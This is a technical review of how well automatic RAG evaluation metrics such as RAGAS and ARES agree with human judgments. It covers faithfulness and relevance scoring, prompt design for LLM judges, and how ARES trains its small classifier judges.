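Answer similarity is the cosine similarity between the two texts' embeddings. Answer correctness is a weighted average of factual correctness (0.75) and answer similarity (0.25).

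The system retrieved one passage per question, which made it easy to compare scores when the passage was right with scores when it was wrong. These are the averages with the open model Mistral-7B and the embedding model bge-large. The last column divides the gap between each pair of averages by the typical spread of the scores.

| Metric | Needs a reference? | Right passage (502 questions) | Wrong passage (213) | Gap in standard deviations |
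|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | No | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.7 |
| Answer relevance | No | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.4 |
| Context relevance | No | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Answer similarity | Yes | 0.73 | 0.61 | 1.3 |
| Factual correctness | Yes | 0.77 | 0.24 | 1.7 |

An answer drawn from the wrong passage can still address the question, so the small gap for answer relevance isn't a fault in itself. The result for context relevance is more worrying, because this metric is supposed to detect useless passages. Its average fell only from 0.29 to 0.16, with a standard deviation above 0.25 in each group. The groups overlap so much that a score of 0.2 is little help in judging whether the retriever found the right section.

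Faithfulness did better, and some of the evidence came from a side effect of training. After the researchers fine-tuned Mistral to follow instructions on telecom material, it answered more questions correctly from memory when the passage was wrong. On questions with wrong passages, its factual correctness rose from 0.24 to 0.36 and its faithfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.58, as the two metrics should when a model ignores its context but still answers correctly.

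Experts marked the answers from three versions of Mistral as correct or wrong. Roychowdhury and colleagues calculated how often high RAGAS scores went to correct answers and low scores to wrong ones.

| Model that wrote the answers | Scores considered | Factual correctness | Faithfulness | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Over 0.7: share correct | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| | Under 0.3: share wrong | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
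| With instruction tuning | Over 0.7: share correct | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| | Under 0.3: share wrong | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| With further pre-training and instruction tuning | Over 0.7: share correct | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| | Under 0.3: share wrong | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

They concluded that both metrics align well with expert judgment, which seems fair for factual correctness but generous for faithfulness. How much the faithfulness figure of 0.74 adds depends on the share of all answers that were correct. The retriever found the right passage about 70% of the time. If about 70% of the answers were also correct, a high faithfulness score would raise a developer's confidence in an answer only from 70% to 74%. A low score would be much more informative, raising the chance of a wrong answer from 30% to 71%. Some mismatch is inevitable because faithfulness isn't meant to measure correctness.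 Factual correctness did better, but it needs reference answers, so its success doesn't help someone who chose RAGAS to avoid writing them.

No table in the study compares answer relevance or context relevance with expert ratings. Roychowdhury and colleagues distrust these two metrics because of how the formulas work and what they saw in the judge's saved replies. Some of the questions generated for answer relevance were trivial paraphrases, and others were wrong. The cosine similarity also has no fixed meaning.

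Their results illustrate that last complaint. With the right passage, answer relevance averaged 0.90 with one embedding model, 0.78 with bge-large, and 0.55 with a version of bge-large trained on telecom text. Faithfulness was 0.91 with all three. The telecom training had raised the number of right passages retrieved from 502 to 526, so a team watching answer relevance would have seen a large drop after a change that improved the system.

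### What the saved replies look like

One question asked what CAMEL Phase 3 is a prerequisite for. (CAMEL is a standard that lets operators run their own services on mobile networks.) The system answered MSP Phase 2. To score context relevance, the judge extracted a sentence that made exactly this claim, and the expert confirmed that it was the right one. But to score faithfulness, the same judge split the answer into several statements and rejected them all, on the grounds that MSP Phase 2 uses certain features of CAMEL Phase 3, which doesn't necessarily make one a prerequisite for the other. The answer scored 0 for faithfulness although the context supported it.

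Faithfulness scores for refusals were erratic. In two of the examples, the system replied that it had found no answer. The judge turned each reply into statements about what the text lacked and checked them against the context. It gave one refusal a faithfulness score of 1 and the other a 0. The expert disagreed with the 0, because the answer wasn't in the context.

In another example, the context included a sentence that fully answered the question, and the system answered correctly. Context relevance was only 0.018, or about one relevant sentence in 55. The judge made no mistake, and the score was low because the retriever had returned a long section of a technical standard, as retrievers usually do with such documents.

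Of these failures, only the CAMEL one looks like a possible problem with domain knowledge, and it could instead come from too strict a reading of the word "prerequisite". The others would happen with any subject.

### Fiction and Italian finance

Oro, Granata and colleagues, in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, compared easy and difficult material directly, using 50 questions about books, 50 about film scripts and 50 about Italian asset management. Three experts in the subject rated each answer from 1 to 5 and agreed on a final mark. The table gives the Spearman correlation between that mark and two RAGAS metrics, each run with two language-model judges.

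| Metric and judge | Books | Film scripts | Italian finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer relevance, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Answer relevance, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Answer correctness, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Answer correctness, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

With 50 answers, a correlation must be above roughly 0.28 to be clearly different from zero. The correlation for answer relevance is that high only on film scripts.

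Finance does look harder than fiction, but the finance questions were also in Italian, often needed information from several paragraphs, and had long conversational reference answers. Changing the judge from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo raised the correlation for answer correctness in finance from 0.05 to 0.53, without a finance-specific prompt. At least some of what looks like a poor fit between a generic prompt and a specialised domain may therefore be due to a weak model. The stronger judge brought no comparable gain for answer relevance, whose formula leaves less for a better model to improve.

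The rating scale also put answer relevance at a disadvantage. The lowest mark was for answers that were "totally incorrect or irrelevant", so a wrong answer that addressed the question directly should get a low mark from the experts but a high answer relevance score from RAGAS.

### A weak correlation with the wrong target

The same problem affects the study at Orange, which scored answers to 96 French business questions. Brabant had two colleagues rate each answer on a single scale that combined factual accuracy and relevance.

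| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Factual and relevant, with the right amount of detail |
| 4 | Factual, but with useful details missing or too many unimportant ones |
| 3 | Partly correct, or "I don't know" when the reference has the answer |
| 2 | Factually incorrect |
| 1 | Off topic |

The raters were employees with expertise in language technology, and one had helped to write the questions. Their marks had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with each other, which is about the most we can reasonably expect from any automatic metric. The faithfulness and hallucination metrics fell far short of that, correlating only weakly with the raters' marks. In a sample this small, a correlation under about 0.2 could be noise.

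The low correlation shows that faithfulness can't stand in for overall quality, although some developers use it that way. It doesn't show how often the judge misread the context, because a correct faithfulness score can still differ from the raters' score. For example, an answer that exactly repeats an old price list should get full marks for faithfulness and a 2 from the raters.

Replacing the language-model judge with people would show how much of the weakness comes from the definition of faithfulness. Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Seeing Through the MIRAGE*, using articles that three versions of a system had written from videos. Some annotators gave each article an overall mark from 1 to 5. Annotators also checked each claim against the videos, which amounts to scoring faithfulness by hand. The rankings from the two kinds of judgment had an average Kendall's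 tau of only 0.12, so even human checks of support hardly predicted which article people would prefer.

RAGAS faithfulness, adapted to video, had a tau of 0.18 with the overall marks, compared with 0.09 for answer relevance and 0.23 for context relevance. By the standard of the human checkers, 0.18 isn't bad. But faithfulness should at least agree with people who check support, and its tau with them was only 0.03, while the researchers' own similar metric reached 0.73. Both metrics break an article into claims and look for support. One large difference is that RAGAS looks in whatever the system retrieved, while the other metric looks in all the relevant videos, which the human checkers had watched. This difference may explain a good part of the gap. There were also only three versions of the system, which gave just three pairs to order per topic, and current models are much worse at checking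 claims against video than against text.

### Easy questions and good metrics

Strong correlations can also mislead. In Brabant's results, a retrieval metric from RAGChecker, a rival library, had a correlation near 0.7 with the marks for the answers, although it is only supposed to grade the passages. The actual share of the reference words that the retriever had found correlated with the same marks at 0.35. It is hard to believe that a score for retrieval alone could predict the quality of the answers so much better than that.

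Brabant suspects that the metric partly measures how easy each question is. The example below shows a made-up metric that measures only that, alongside human marks for two systems.

| Question | People's mark, system A | People's mark, system B | Metric, both systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 5 | 4 | 0.9 |
| Easy | 4 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Hard | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Very hard | 2 | 1 | 0.3 |

The metric's scores have a correlation of 1 with the human marks when system A or system B is tested alone. But people rated A higher than B on every question, while the metric gives both systems an average of 0.6.

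The Orange study tested only one system, so it can't separate the two explanations. Oro and colleagues also tested a single system, so their correlations can't separate them either, including the high 0.79 for answer correctness on film scripts. One remedy is to compute the correlation across several systems for each question separately and then average the results, so that question difficulty is the same for everything being compared. WikiEval has other faults, but it avoids this problem because both versions in each pair belong to the same question.

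Question difficulty usually raises correlations, so it gives much more reason to doubt the strong results from single systems than the weak ones.

### Why one study found strong agreement

The most favourable recent evidence comes from *ragR*, whose R package reimplements four RAGAS metrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The test used 30 questions each on an anatomy textbook, a UNESCO policy brief on social media, and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Two annotators labelled the same items as the judge, down to the individual statements it had extracted, so people and judge were answering the same question, unlike in the Orange study. The annotators and the judge gave the same label 80% to 99% of the time, depending on the metric and the text.

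But nearly everything in the test was good. All 90 questions had an answer in the source, and the capable model that acted as judge had also written the answers. As a result, the annotators found only about 26 unsupported statements out of 383. The researchers chose this setup deliberately to test the metrics on cases the metrics can handle, since RAGAS has no sensible way to score an "I don't know".

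The table gives the results for faithfulness. The last column is an estimate of how often a judge that passed every statement would have agreed with the annotators. It is based on the annotators' agreement with each other and their kappa, which together determine roughly what share of the statements they passed.

| Text | Agreement between people (kappa) | Judge's agreement with people (kappa) | A judge that passes everything |
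|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 95.4% (0.60) | 90.1% (0.26) | about 94% |
| Policy brief | 95.4% (0.62) | 93.1% (−0.01) | about 94% |
| *Alice* | 96.1% (0.75) | 90.3% (0.30) | about 92% |

On all three texts, a judge that marked every statement as supported would have agreed with people slightly more often than the real judge did. *ragR* attributes the low kappas to the rarity of unsupported statements, which makes kappa depend on a handful of items. That is true, but the two annotators still reached kappas of 0.60 to 0.75 on the same statements. The annotators mostly agreed on which statements were unsupported, while the judge mostly flagged different ones. A faithfulness metric is meant to find unsupported statements, so the judge did poorly despite its high percentage agreement.

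We can't learn much from answer relevance here. Both annotators rated every answer on anatomy and the policy brief as fully relevant, so there were no differences for a metric to detect. The judge's scores, rounded to the same three-point scale, were lower for some of those answers and matched the annotators' ratings on 90% of the anatomy answers and 80% of the policy brief answers. On *Alice*, the annotators found a few weaker answers, but the judge gave its low scores to different ones.

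The results for grading passages are encouraging. For context precision, the judge decides whether each retrieved passage was useful, a yes-or-no question much closer to ARES's label than to the old RAGAS ratio. Useful and useless passages were both common, so the judge could not reach high agreement by giving the same answer every time. Over 450 passages, its kappa with people was 0.66 on anatomy, 0.59 on the policy brief and 0.72 on *Alice*, while the annotators' kappa with each other was about 0.9. An untailored, general-purpose judge was clearly useful for this task, though it agreed with the annotators much less than they agreed with each other.

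The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. When nearly every answer is good, almost any lenient judge will match a high percentage of people's labels, but those labels vary too little for a correlation to be very informative. Orange's questions included 15 with no answer in the documents, and its scale covered several kinds of failure, so a judge that passed everything would have had no correlation with people's scores.

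### The figure of 0.55

Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, summarizes how well RAGAS scores track human ratings as a harmonic mean of 0.55. The paper introduces RIKER, a benchmark that generates documents from known facts so that no LLM judge is needed, and uses the figure to help make the case for it. A summary table in the paper shortens the figure to "0.55 human correlation" and applies it to LLM judges in general.

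RIKER takes the figure from a 2024 post on the technical blog of Beatrust, a company, and doesn't mention which metrics the post tested, on how many answers, or with which judge. It's also unclear which values went into the harmonic mean. A mean of about 0.55 could come from two values of 0.55, or from 0.9 and 0.4, which would describe one excellent metric and one mediocre one. Without the separate values, the figure isn't evidence about any particular RAGAS metric, let alone about LLM judges as a group.

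### Does the subject make the difference?

If generic prompts misjudge specialised material, agreement with people should be lower on that material. The evidence for this is weaker than the list of technical domains suggests. Oro and colleagues found lower correlations in finance, but a better model recovered much of the loss for answer correctness. In *ragR*, the judge's kappa on anatomy passages fell between those for the policy brief and *Alice*, so the medical text wasn't the hardest.

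The anatomy test also didn't compare scores with doctors' judgments. The researchers told the annotators to use only the text provided, which is the right instruction for faithfulness, but it means the test can't show what a clinician would have noticed, such as two names for the same structure, or a passage that looks relevant to a layperson but concerns another condition. An expert's examples in a prompt might prevent errors of this kind. Ericsson did use experts, but they marked the correctness of the answers rather than the relevance of the passages.

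None of these studies changed only the prompt. They show that the faithfulness score is good at separating grounded answers from guesses, but there is much less evidence that it catches single errors. They also show that the original context relevance score was weak even on general knowledge from Wikipedia, so a lack of telecoms examples can't fully explain its trouble in telecoms.

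## Why might a prompt not written for the domain misjudge relevance?

Saad-Falcon and colleagues criticize RAGAS for relying on "a fixed set of heuristically hand-written prompts". They say the prompts adapt little to a new setting, such as a new document collection, and carry no guarantee of quality.

The lack of a guarantee has little to do with the domain, since a prompt written for phone contracts wouldn't come with one either. ARES gets its guarantee from prediction-powered inference (PPI), a statistical method that uses a small human-labelled sample to correct a judge's average score and give a confidence interval. PPI works with any judge, and the ARES researchers also applied it to a GPT-3.5 judge they had only prompted. In principle, a developer could apply it to RAGAS too.

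The complaint about adaptability combines three problems: the prompt may describe the wrong task, it may set the wrong standard of relevance, or the judge may know too little about the subject to recognise a useful passage. Each problem needs a different fix, and often that fix isn't training.

### When the input is not a question

The RAGAS prompts are written for a user who has asked a question. That suits most of the datasets in the ARES experiments, but the input is a claim to check in FEVER and a conversation in Wizard of Wikipedia.

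Suppose the claim is "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899" and the retriever finds a passage that gives the year as 1889. A fact-checker would need this passage. Under the RAGAS prompt for context relevance, the judge must extract sentences that could help answer "the following question", but it is given a claim instead. A sensible judge would read the claim as "Is it true that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899?" and extract the sentence with the date. A more literal judge might find no question and return "Insufficient Information", which scores 0. Another might extract only sentences that support the claim and omit the one that refutes it.

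Conversational messages are even less like questions. If a user writes "I've just taken up the guitar and my fingers are killing me", a passage about softer nylon strings would help a chatbot reply. But the user hasn't asked a question, so no sentence in the passage can answer one.

RAGAS's answer relevance metric is even less suited to claims, because it has the judge guess the question from the answer, and a FEVER system outputs only "SUPPORTS" or "REFUTES". A judge given only "REFUTES" can't tell that the claim was about the Eiffel Tower. Slightly rewording the prompt wouldn't help, because the method needs an answer that reveals the question.

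Saad-Falcon and colleagues wrote their GPT-3.5 judge different context relevance prompts for different datasets. All the prompts require a "Yes" or "No" and have room for solved examples.

| Dataset | Role given to the judge | What the judge decides about the document |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MultiRC, ReCoRD | None | Whether it is sufficient for answering the question |
| FEVER | Expert fact-checking agent | Whether it is sufficient for determining if the statement is factual |
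| Wizard of Wikipedia | Expert dialogue agent | Whether it is relevant for responding to the dialogue |

The researchers tailored the prompts only slightly. In those that grade answers, they just replaced the word "question" with "statement" or "dialogue". ReCoRD kept the question wording, even though its inputs are statements with a missing name to fill in. GPT-3.5 still judged context relevance more accurately on ReCoRD than on FEVER, which had its own wording, though ReCoRD may just be easier.

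A wrong task description is easy to fix. Replacing "question" with "claim" in the prompt requires no labelling, so it keeps the advantage that defenders of RAGAS can fairly cite for a fixed prompt. Adding one demonstration would probably work too, if it showed a claim, a passage that refutes it, and the verdict "relevant".

If a wrong task description were causing errors, a judge should do much worse on claims and conversations than on questions, and better wording should close most of the gap. In *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections*, Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on conversations, using GPT-3.5 to label passages for TREC iKAT 23, a collection of personalised dialogues with human relevance labels. Every prompt included a version of the user's message that made sense on its own. On yes-or-no labels, GPT-3.5's kappa with people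 was 0.21 with instructions alone, 0.24 with an example of an ideal reply added, and 0.27 when the prompt also included the earlier conversation. On a smaller set with more equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant passages, adding the conversation lowered kappa from 0.50 to 0.45. Explaining the task more fully therefore did little for GPT-3.5's yes-or-no labels, although it helped more on a finer scale from 0 to 4.

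Llama-3.1 agreed well with people after fine-tuning on some of the human labels. But every user query in the test also appeared in the training data, with at least one relevant and one irrelevant passage, so the model had already trained on examples of what people counted as relevant to each query.

A stronger model may work out the task for itself. In *RAGBench*, Friel, Belyi and Sanyal (2024) used GPT-4 to label passages from the mock systems that Saad-Falcon and colleagues had built. Their prompt describes someone answering a question and presents every input as "the question", including FEVER's claims and the conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia. GPT-4's labels still ranked the systems by context relevance perfectly on both datasets, with a Kendall's tau of 1.0. On HotpotQA, which has real questions, tau was 0.87. GPT-4 could have ranked the systems perfectly while mislabelling many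 passages, but if the wording had seriously confused it, the rankings on FEVER and Wizard of Wikipedia should have suffered. Models have improved a great deal since then, so mismatched wording is probably the least serious of the problems today.

### Three meanings of "relevant"

A judge can understand the task and still apply a standard that the developer didn't want. "Relevant" might mean that the context is sufficient to answer the question, that it is helpful, or that it contains little unrelated material. The table applies these standards to the Orange customer who asks about cancellation fees after a price increase.

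| Context | Sufficient? | Helpful? | Share of useful sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule on fees, in one sentence | Yes | Yes | 1/1 |
| The rule and 19 sentences on other subjects | Yes | Yes | 1/20 |
| Two sentences on which contracts the increase affects, without the rule | No | Yes | 2/2 |
| Ten sentences on moving house | No | No | 0/10 |

A context that doesn't answer the question can get the highest RAGAS score (the third row), unless the judge returns "Insufficient Information". Saad-Falcon and colleagues required sufficiency for questions and claims but only relevance for conversations. That seems reasonable, because there is no single correct friendly reply about sore fingers that a passage would need to support.

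Problems arise when the judge applies a different standard from the one the people checking it have in mind, even though none of these standards is wrong in general. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025), for example, notes that yes-or-no labels are easy to interpret but can oversimplify degrees of relevance.

If most of a judge's errors go in the same direction, and a new scoring rule removes many of them without any change in its replies, that would suggest the judge is using the wrong standard of relevance. Friel and colleagues first counted a context as relevant if GPT-4 had marked any sentence in it as useful, then rescored the same replies by the share of useful sentences, much as RAGAS does. The table shows Kendall's tau with the true ranking of the mock systems.

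| Scoring rule | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | FEVER | Wizard of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any useful sentence | 1.0 | 0.87 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of useful sentences | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 1.0 |

They attribute the difference to the varying length of the contexts. On FEVER, the formula alone lowered tau from 1.0 to 0.77, since the model, prompt and replies were the same. Someone who saw only the 0.77 might well have blamed the prompt for not being written for fact-checking.

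In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with the official answers. It disagreed with human raters on 11.7% of GPT-4o's answers, and in nearly all of those cases (10.8% of the total) it was stricter than they were. It rejected some answers that were consistent with the official answer but less specific. A sentence in the prompt about how much detail to require might prevent many of these errors.

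Stating the standard more exactly in the prompt can greatly improve a judge's agreement with people. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 chose the better of two responses, and adding a checklist of criteria raised its kappa with experts from 0.61 to 0.68 on summaries and from 0.49 to 0.79 on other written content. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) found an even wider range when Qwen3-Next judged document relevance. Its kappa with people ranged from almost zero to 0.6, depending on how the prompt described what the searcher wanted.

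Some of this sensitivity is unrelated to the domain. In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) gave the same guidelines to 15 people with publications in information retrieval and 15 language models, and asked them to write relevance prompts. After removing unusable prompts, they tested the rest on web-search passages with official human labels. When GPT-4o judged whether passages were relevant, its average kappa was 0.43 with model-written prompts and 0.27 with human-written ones.

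Arabzadeh and Clarke conclude that GPT-4o is highly consistent across most prompts, while two small models, LLaMA 3.2 and Mistral, vary much more, but their figures only partly support this. With human-written prompts, GPT-4o's kappa on yes-or-no labels had a variance of 0.098, compared with 0.041 for LLaMA and 0.051 for Mistral. GPT-4o must have done very badly with at least a few prompts from people who knew the subject. A strong model therefore gives some protection against poor wording, but a developer still has to test the prompt.

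With all three models, UMBRELA was one of the best prompts for grading relevance from 0 to 3. It is an open-source copy of Microsoft Bing's relevance judge, and it breaks relevance into parts, such as how trustworthy a passage is and how well it matches the searcher's intent. Arabzadeh and Clarke suspect that this keeps the model from using its own idea of relevance. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) also proposes splitting relevance into explicit criteria, and neither approach needs a separate prompt for each domain.

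### Learning the standard from examples

People often can't say exactly what they count as relevant, but they can label examples. *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (Otero and Parapar, 2026) tested several ways of using such labels to show a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, what counts as relevant. People labelled the top few documents for each search topic, and the model labelled the rest. In one version, the prompt included the labelled documents as demonstrations. In another, the model first used those documents to write a description of what made a document relevant to the topic, and the prompt included only that description.

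The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's "relevant" labels that were correct with the share of relevant documents the model found.

| What the prompt included | Short passages (TREC DL-19) | Long documents (TREC-8) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| All the documents people had labelled relevant | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| The model's description of those documents | 0.88 | 0.83 |
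| The organisers' own description of the topic | – | 0.77 |

Both demonstrations and descriptions helped a lot. On long documents, the description did far better than the demonstrations, probably because a small model can't use several full documents well. For these documents, a single relevant document as an example also beat the whole set, with an F1 of 0.77.

These results support tailored demonstrations less strongly than they appear to, because the examples came from the same search topic as the documents that the model had to label. That is much finer tailoring than ARES's case against fixed prompts requires. A developer at Orange would start with labelled examples for some customers' questions and need to grade contexts for new ones. An example about cancellation fees shows the judge roughly how strict to be about a question on roaming charges, but not which facts matter.

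When Otero and Parapar ran the one-example version ten times on the short passages, with a different randomly chosen example each time, the F1 for many individual queries varied substantially. So if replacing the RAGAS demonstration with one from telecoms improved the scores, the improvement might come from that particular example rather than from its subject. A fair test would need several examples from each domain.

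Demonstrations can make a judge worse. In *RAGalyst*, Gao, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested how well judges could tell whether a passage was sufficient to answer a question. They used 500 items from SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages in which many of the questions look answerable but aren't. With a hand-written prompt, GPT-4o mini's verdicts had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with the correct labels. This fell to 0.67 with each of two programs designed to improve instructions automatically, and to 0.63 with labelled demonstrations. Changing the model had a much larger effect, with correlations ranging from 0.44 for GPT-4.1 nano to 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, these were ordinary questions about Wikipedia, so the original prompt already described the task well and demonstrations may have had little to fix.

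*Climate Finance Bench* (2025) also found that the model mattered more than the prompt's wording, this time on specialised material. A judge compared 330 RAG answers with reference answers and marked each as correct, incomplete or incorrect. Adding the question to the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's strict agreement with people from 50.0% to 54.2%, and switching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised agreement to 68.7%. With "correct" and "incomplete" merged into one label, both models agreed with people about 84% of the time. So the stronger model, without demonstrations, was better mainly at distinguishing complete from incomplete answers as people did.

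### Does a fixed prompt keep scores comparable?

Developers have a good reason to keep a prompt unchanged. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues point out that if the model and the prompt stay fixed, researchers can collect judgments at different times under the same conditions. A team that rewrote its prompt between March and June couldn't tell whether its retriever had improved or the judge had become more lenient. Keeping the prompt fixed isn't enough, though, because the team would have the same problem if the provider replaced the model.

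Scores from an untailored prompt are harder to compare across domains. Suppose a judge using the same prompt recognises nine in ten useful passages about phone contracts but only six in ten about surgery. Two equally good retrievers, one in each domain, would then get different scores. Tailoring the prompt to each domain could make the scores more comparable if it made the judge equally accurate in both.

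Within one shared test, a generic prompt can rank systems well. The organisers of the 2024 RAG track at TREC, a long-running series of retrieval evaluations, used UMBRELA to grade documents automatically, with the same prompt for every topic. Otero and Parapar cite a rank correlation (tau) of about 0.89 between its ranking of the systems and the human one. But they also describe an entry that a team deliberately built by reordering documents with an LLM prompted to judge relevance. UMBRELA ranked this entry 5th, while people ranked it 28th. UMBRELA favoured a system that selected documents in much the same way as UMBRELA graded them. Tailoring the prompt to a domain wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

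A judge can also be consistently wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, with an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs of raters. Two small judges running on local computers gave highly repeatable scores, but those scores correlated only weakly with the human ratings, according to the summary in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*. Because the people agreed so closely, noise in their ratings can't explain much of the weak correlation.

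### When the judge doesn't know the answer

Some errors would remain even if the prompt described the task and the standard perfectly. Friel and colleagues argue that a judge has to work out the correct answer before it can tell which parts of a context are relevant. Most passages that a retriever returns are on the right subject, so similarity to the question isn't enough to establish relevance. Judging which sentences a system used is easier, because it only requires comparing the context with the answer.

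Suppose a nurse asks whether a patient on warfarin can take ibuprofen, and the retriever finds the sentence "Avoid NSAIDs in patients taking anticoagulants." This answers the question only for a reader who knows that ibuprofen is an NSAID and warfarin is an anticoagulant. Any current model can supply both facts. But it wouldn't have the information that a company's "Fibre Plus" contract belongs to its "tier 2", so it might judge a passage on tier 2 fees irrelevant to a question about Fibre Plus.

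The argument is weaker when a passage states the answer outright. A judge model with no information about Paris could still match "The capital of France is Paris" to a question about France's capital. Domain knowledge matters most when the question and the passage use different terms, or when the answer requires several passages.

If a judge lacks a fact, clearer instructions won't supply it, and demonstrations or training will help only if they include it. A stronger model may have more of the facts, but the simplest way to supply private ones, like the contract tiers, is to put them in the prompt, for example in a glossary. Adding the facts and changing nothing else also tests whether missing knowledge is the problem, because if it is, the errors should disappear.

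Comparisons show that LLM judges differ from experts in some fields, but they rarely isolate the cause. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose between pairs of answers to 25 instructions in their field. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 64% of the time in dietetics and 60% in mental health, while the experts agreed with each other 75% and 72% of the time. In their explanations, experts objected to misleading or harmful advice, such as a likely diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms, while GPT-4 often missed these problems and repeated details that showed an answer had followed the instruction.

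Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised agreement by 4 percentage points in each field, which with 25 instructions is probably one verdict. It is hard to say whether GPT-4 lacked the knowledge to recognize the advice as harmful, or recognized the harm but gave it less weight than the experts did. Asking it directly whether each piece of advice was safe would have helped to distinguish a gap in knowledge from a difference in standards.

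Results in other specialised fields are mixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) found that a model's grades on a Polish legal qualifying exam differed substantially from those of the examining committee. In *QuArch* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded 925 answers on computer architecture and agreed with the experts' consensus 89.4% of the time. The paper compares this with 90.9% agreement among the experts. Their full agreement may have been lower, because that figure seems to count only clashes between "correct" and "incorrect" as disagreements, and not cases where one expert chose "partially correct".

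There is better evidence that supplying knowledge works. For *PRBench* (2025), experts wrote detailed grading criteria for professional tasks, and judges decided whether each response met each criterion. GPT-4.1 reached an average kappa of 0.61 with the experts, about the same as the experts' 0.59 with each other. In *Beyond Case Law*, two raters who had the official answers and the legal documents agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88 and, according to the paper, didn't need specialised legal expertise. A reference answer does work that, according to Friel and colleagues, the judge must otherwise do itself. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), references also raised the average agreement among 11 LLM judges from 76.6% to 81.4%.

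*SAGE* (2025) gives the clearest comparison of a judge's ratings before and after it can search for evidence. When GPT-3.5 graded its own answers to ambiguous questions from memory, it rated 81% of them correct. With search results it rated 64% correct, close to the score of 0.63 from comparing the answers with references. GPT-3.5 had presumably marked its own mistakes as correct, and the evidence corrected this without any training. But these judges graded the correctness of answers, and reference-free judges of relevance normally have only the question and the retrieved passages.

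Missing knowledge also doesn't easily explain why small fine-tuned judges succeed. Friel and colleagues' model, with about 400 million parameters, surely contains less world knowledge than GPT-3.5, yet it estimated context relevance more closely on over half of their datasets. It probably learned what to count as relevant, because its training labels came from GPT-4 under the same definition of relevance as the test labels. The ARES judges are fine-tuned from the same small model, DeBERTa-v3-Large, so any advantage they have over a prompted GPT-3.5 is also unlikely to come from greater factual knowledge.

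## How does ARES build a judge for one domain?

ARES trains small judges on examples that a language model writes from the domain's documents. A developer has to supply the passages that the RAG system searches, at least five example questions with answers, and about 150 or more outputs that people have labelled. ARES uses the human labels to decide when to stop training and, later, to correct the judge's average score, but not as training data.

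### Writing the training data

FLAN-T5 XXL, an open model with 11.3 billion parameters, writes the questions. Its prompt contains a few examples of a document followed by a question, then a new passage and the word "Query:" for the model to continue from. It includes no instructions. The model then writes the answer from a similar prompt that includes the new question. If Orange gave it examples of customers asking about cancellation fees, FLAN-T5 would write questions in a similar style about roaming or moving house. The example in Saad-Falcon and colleagues' package documentation samples 6,189 documents for this step.

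Some of these questions will be too vague to use, such as "What does the customer have to do?" ARES therefore runs an embedding search of the collection with each question and drops the question unless the top result is the passage it was generated from. But this filter probably also removes some good questions whose wording differs from the passage's. For example, a question about ibuprofen might not retrieve a passage that mentions NSAIDs but not ibuprofen. A judge most needs to know the domain for questions like these, so the training data may have too few of them.

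Each remaining question, with its passage and answer, is a positive example. ARES then makes negative examples, half of them weak and half strong.

| Judge | Weak negative | Strong negative |
|---|---|---|
| Context relevance | A random passage from the collection | Another passage from the same document, or a passage with similar words if the document has only one |
| Faithfulness and answer relevance | An answer written for a different passage | An answer that FLAN-T5 wrote to contradict the passage |

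A judge could reject most weak negatives by subject alone. Strong negatives require finer distinctions, but some of their labels will be wrong. For example, if one of Orange's documents states the rule on cancellation fees in its introduction and again at the end, ARES could label the second passage irrelevant to a question that the passage answers.

The contradictory answers also affect what "answer relevance" means. In one of the paper's evaluation examples, the question is where a film's murderer lived before two of his killings. The passage places him in Puget Sound, the answer is "Los Angeles", and the label for answer relevance is negative. Es and colleagues' definition ignores truth, so that answer would be relevant under it, but ARES trains its judge to reject such answers.

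### Training three classifiers

The judges are three separate copies of DeBERTa-v3-Large, one for each quality. This model has 304 million parameters and classifies text rather than writing it. It reads the question, passage and answer together, and an added layer turns the result into a probability p that the label is "yes". With y as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", training minimizes the cross-entropy loss:

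L = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

When the right label is "yes", giving it a probability of 0.9 results in a loss of 0.11 and giving it 0.1 results in a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

After each pass through the training data, ARES measures the judge's loss on the human-labelled examples, and it stops training after three passes without improvement. This should keep the judge from learning too many quirks of FLAN-T5's writing that don't occur in real questions and answers.

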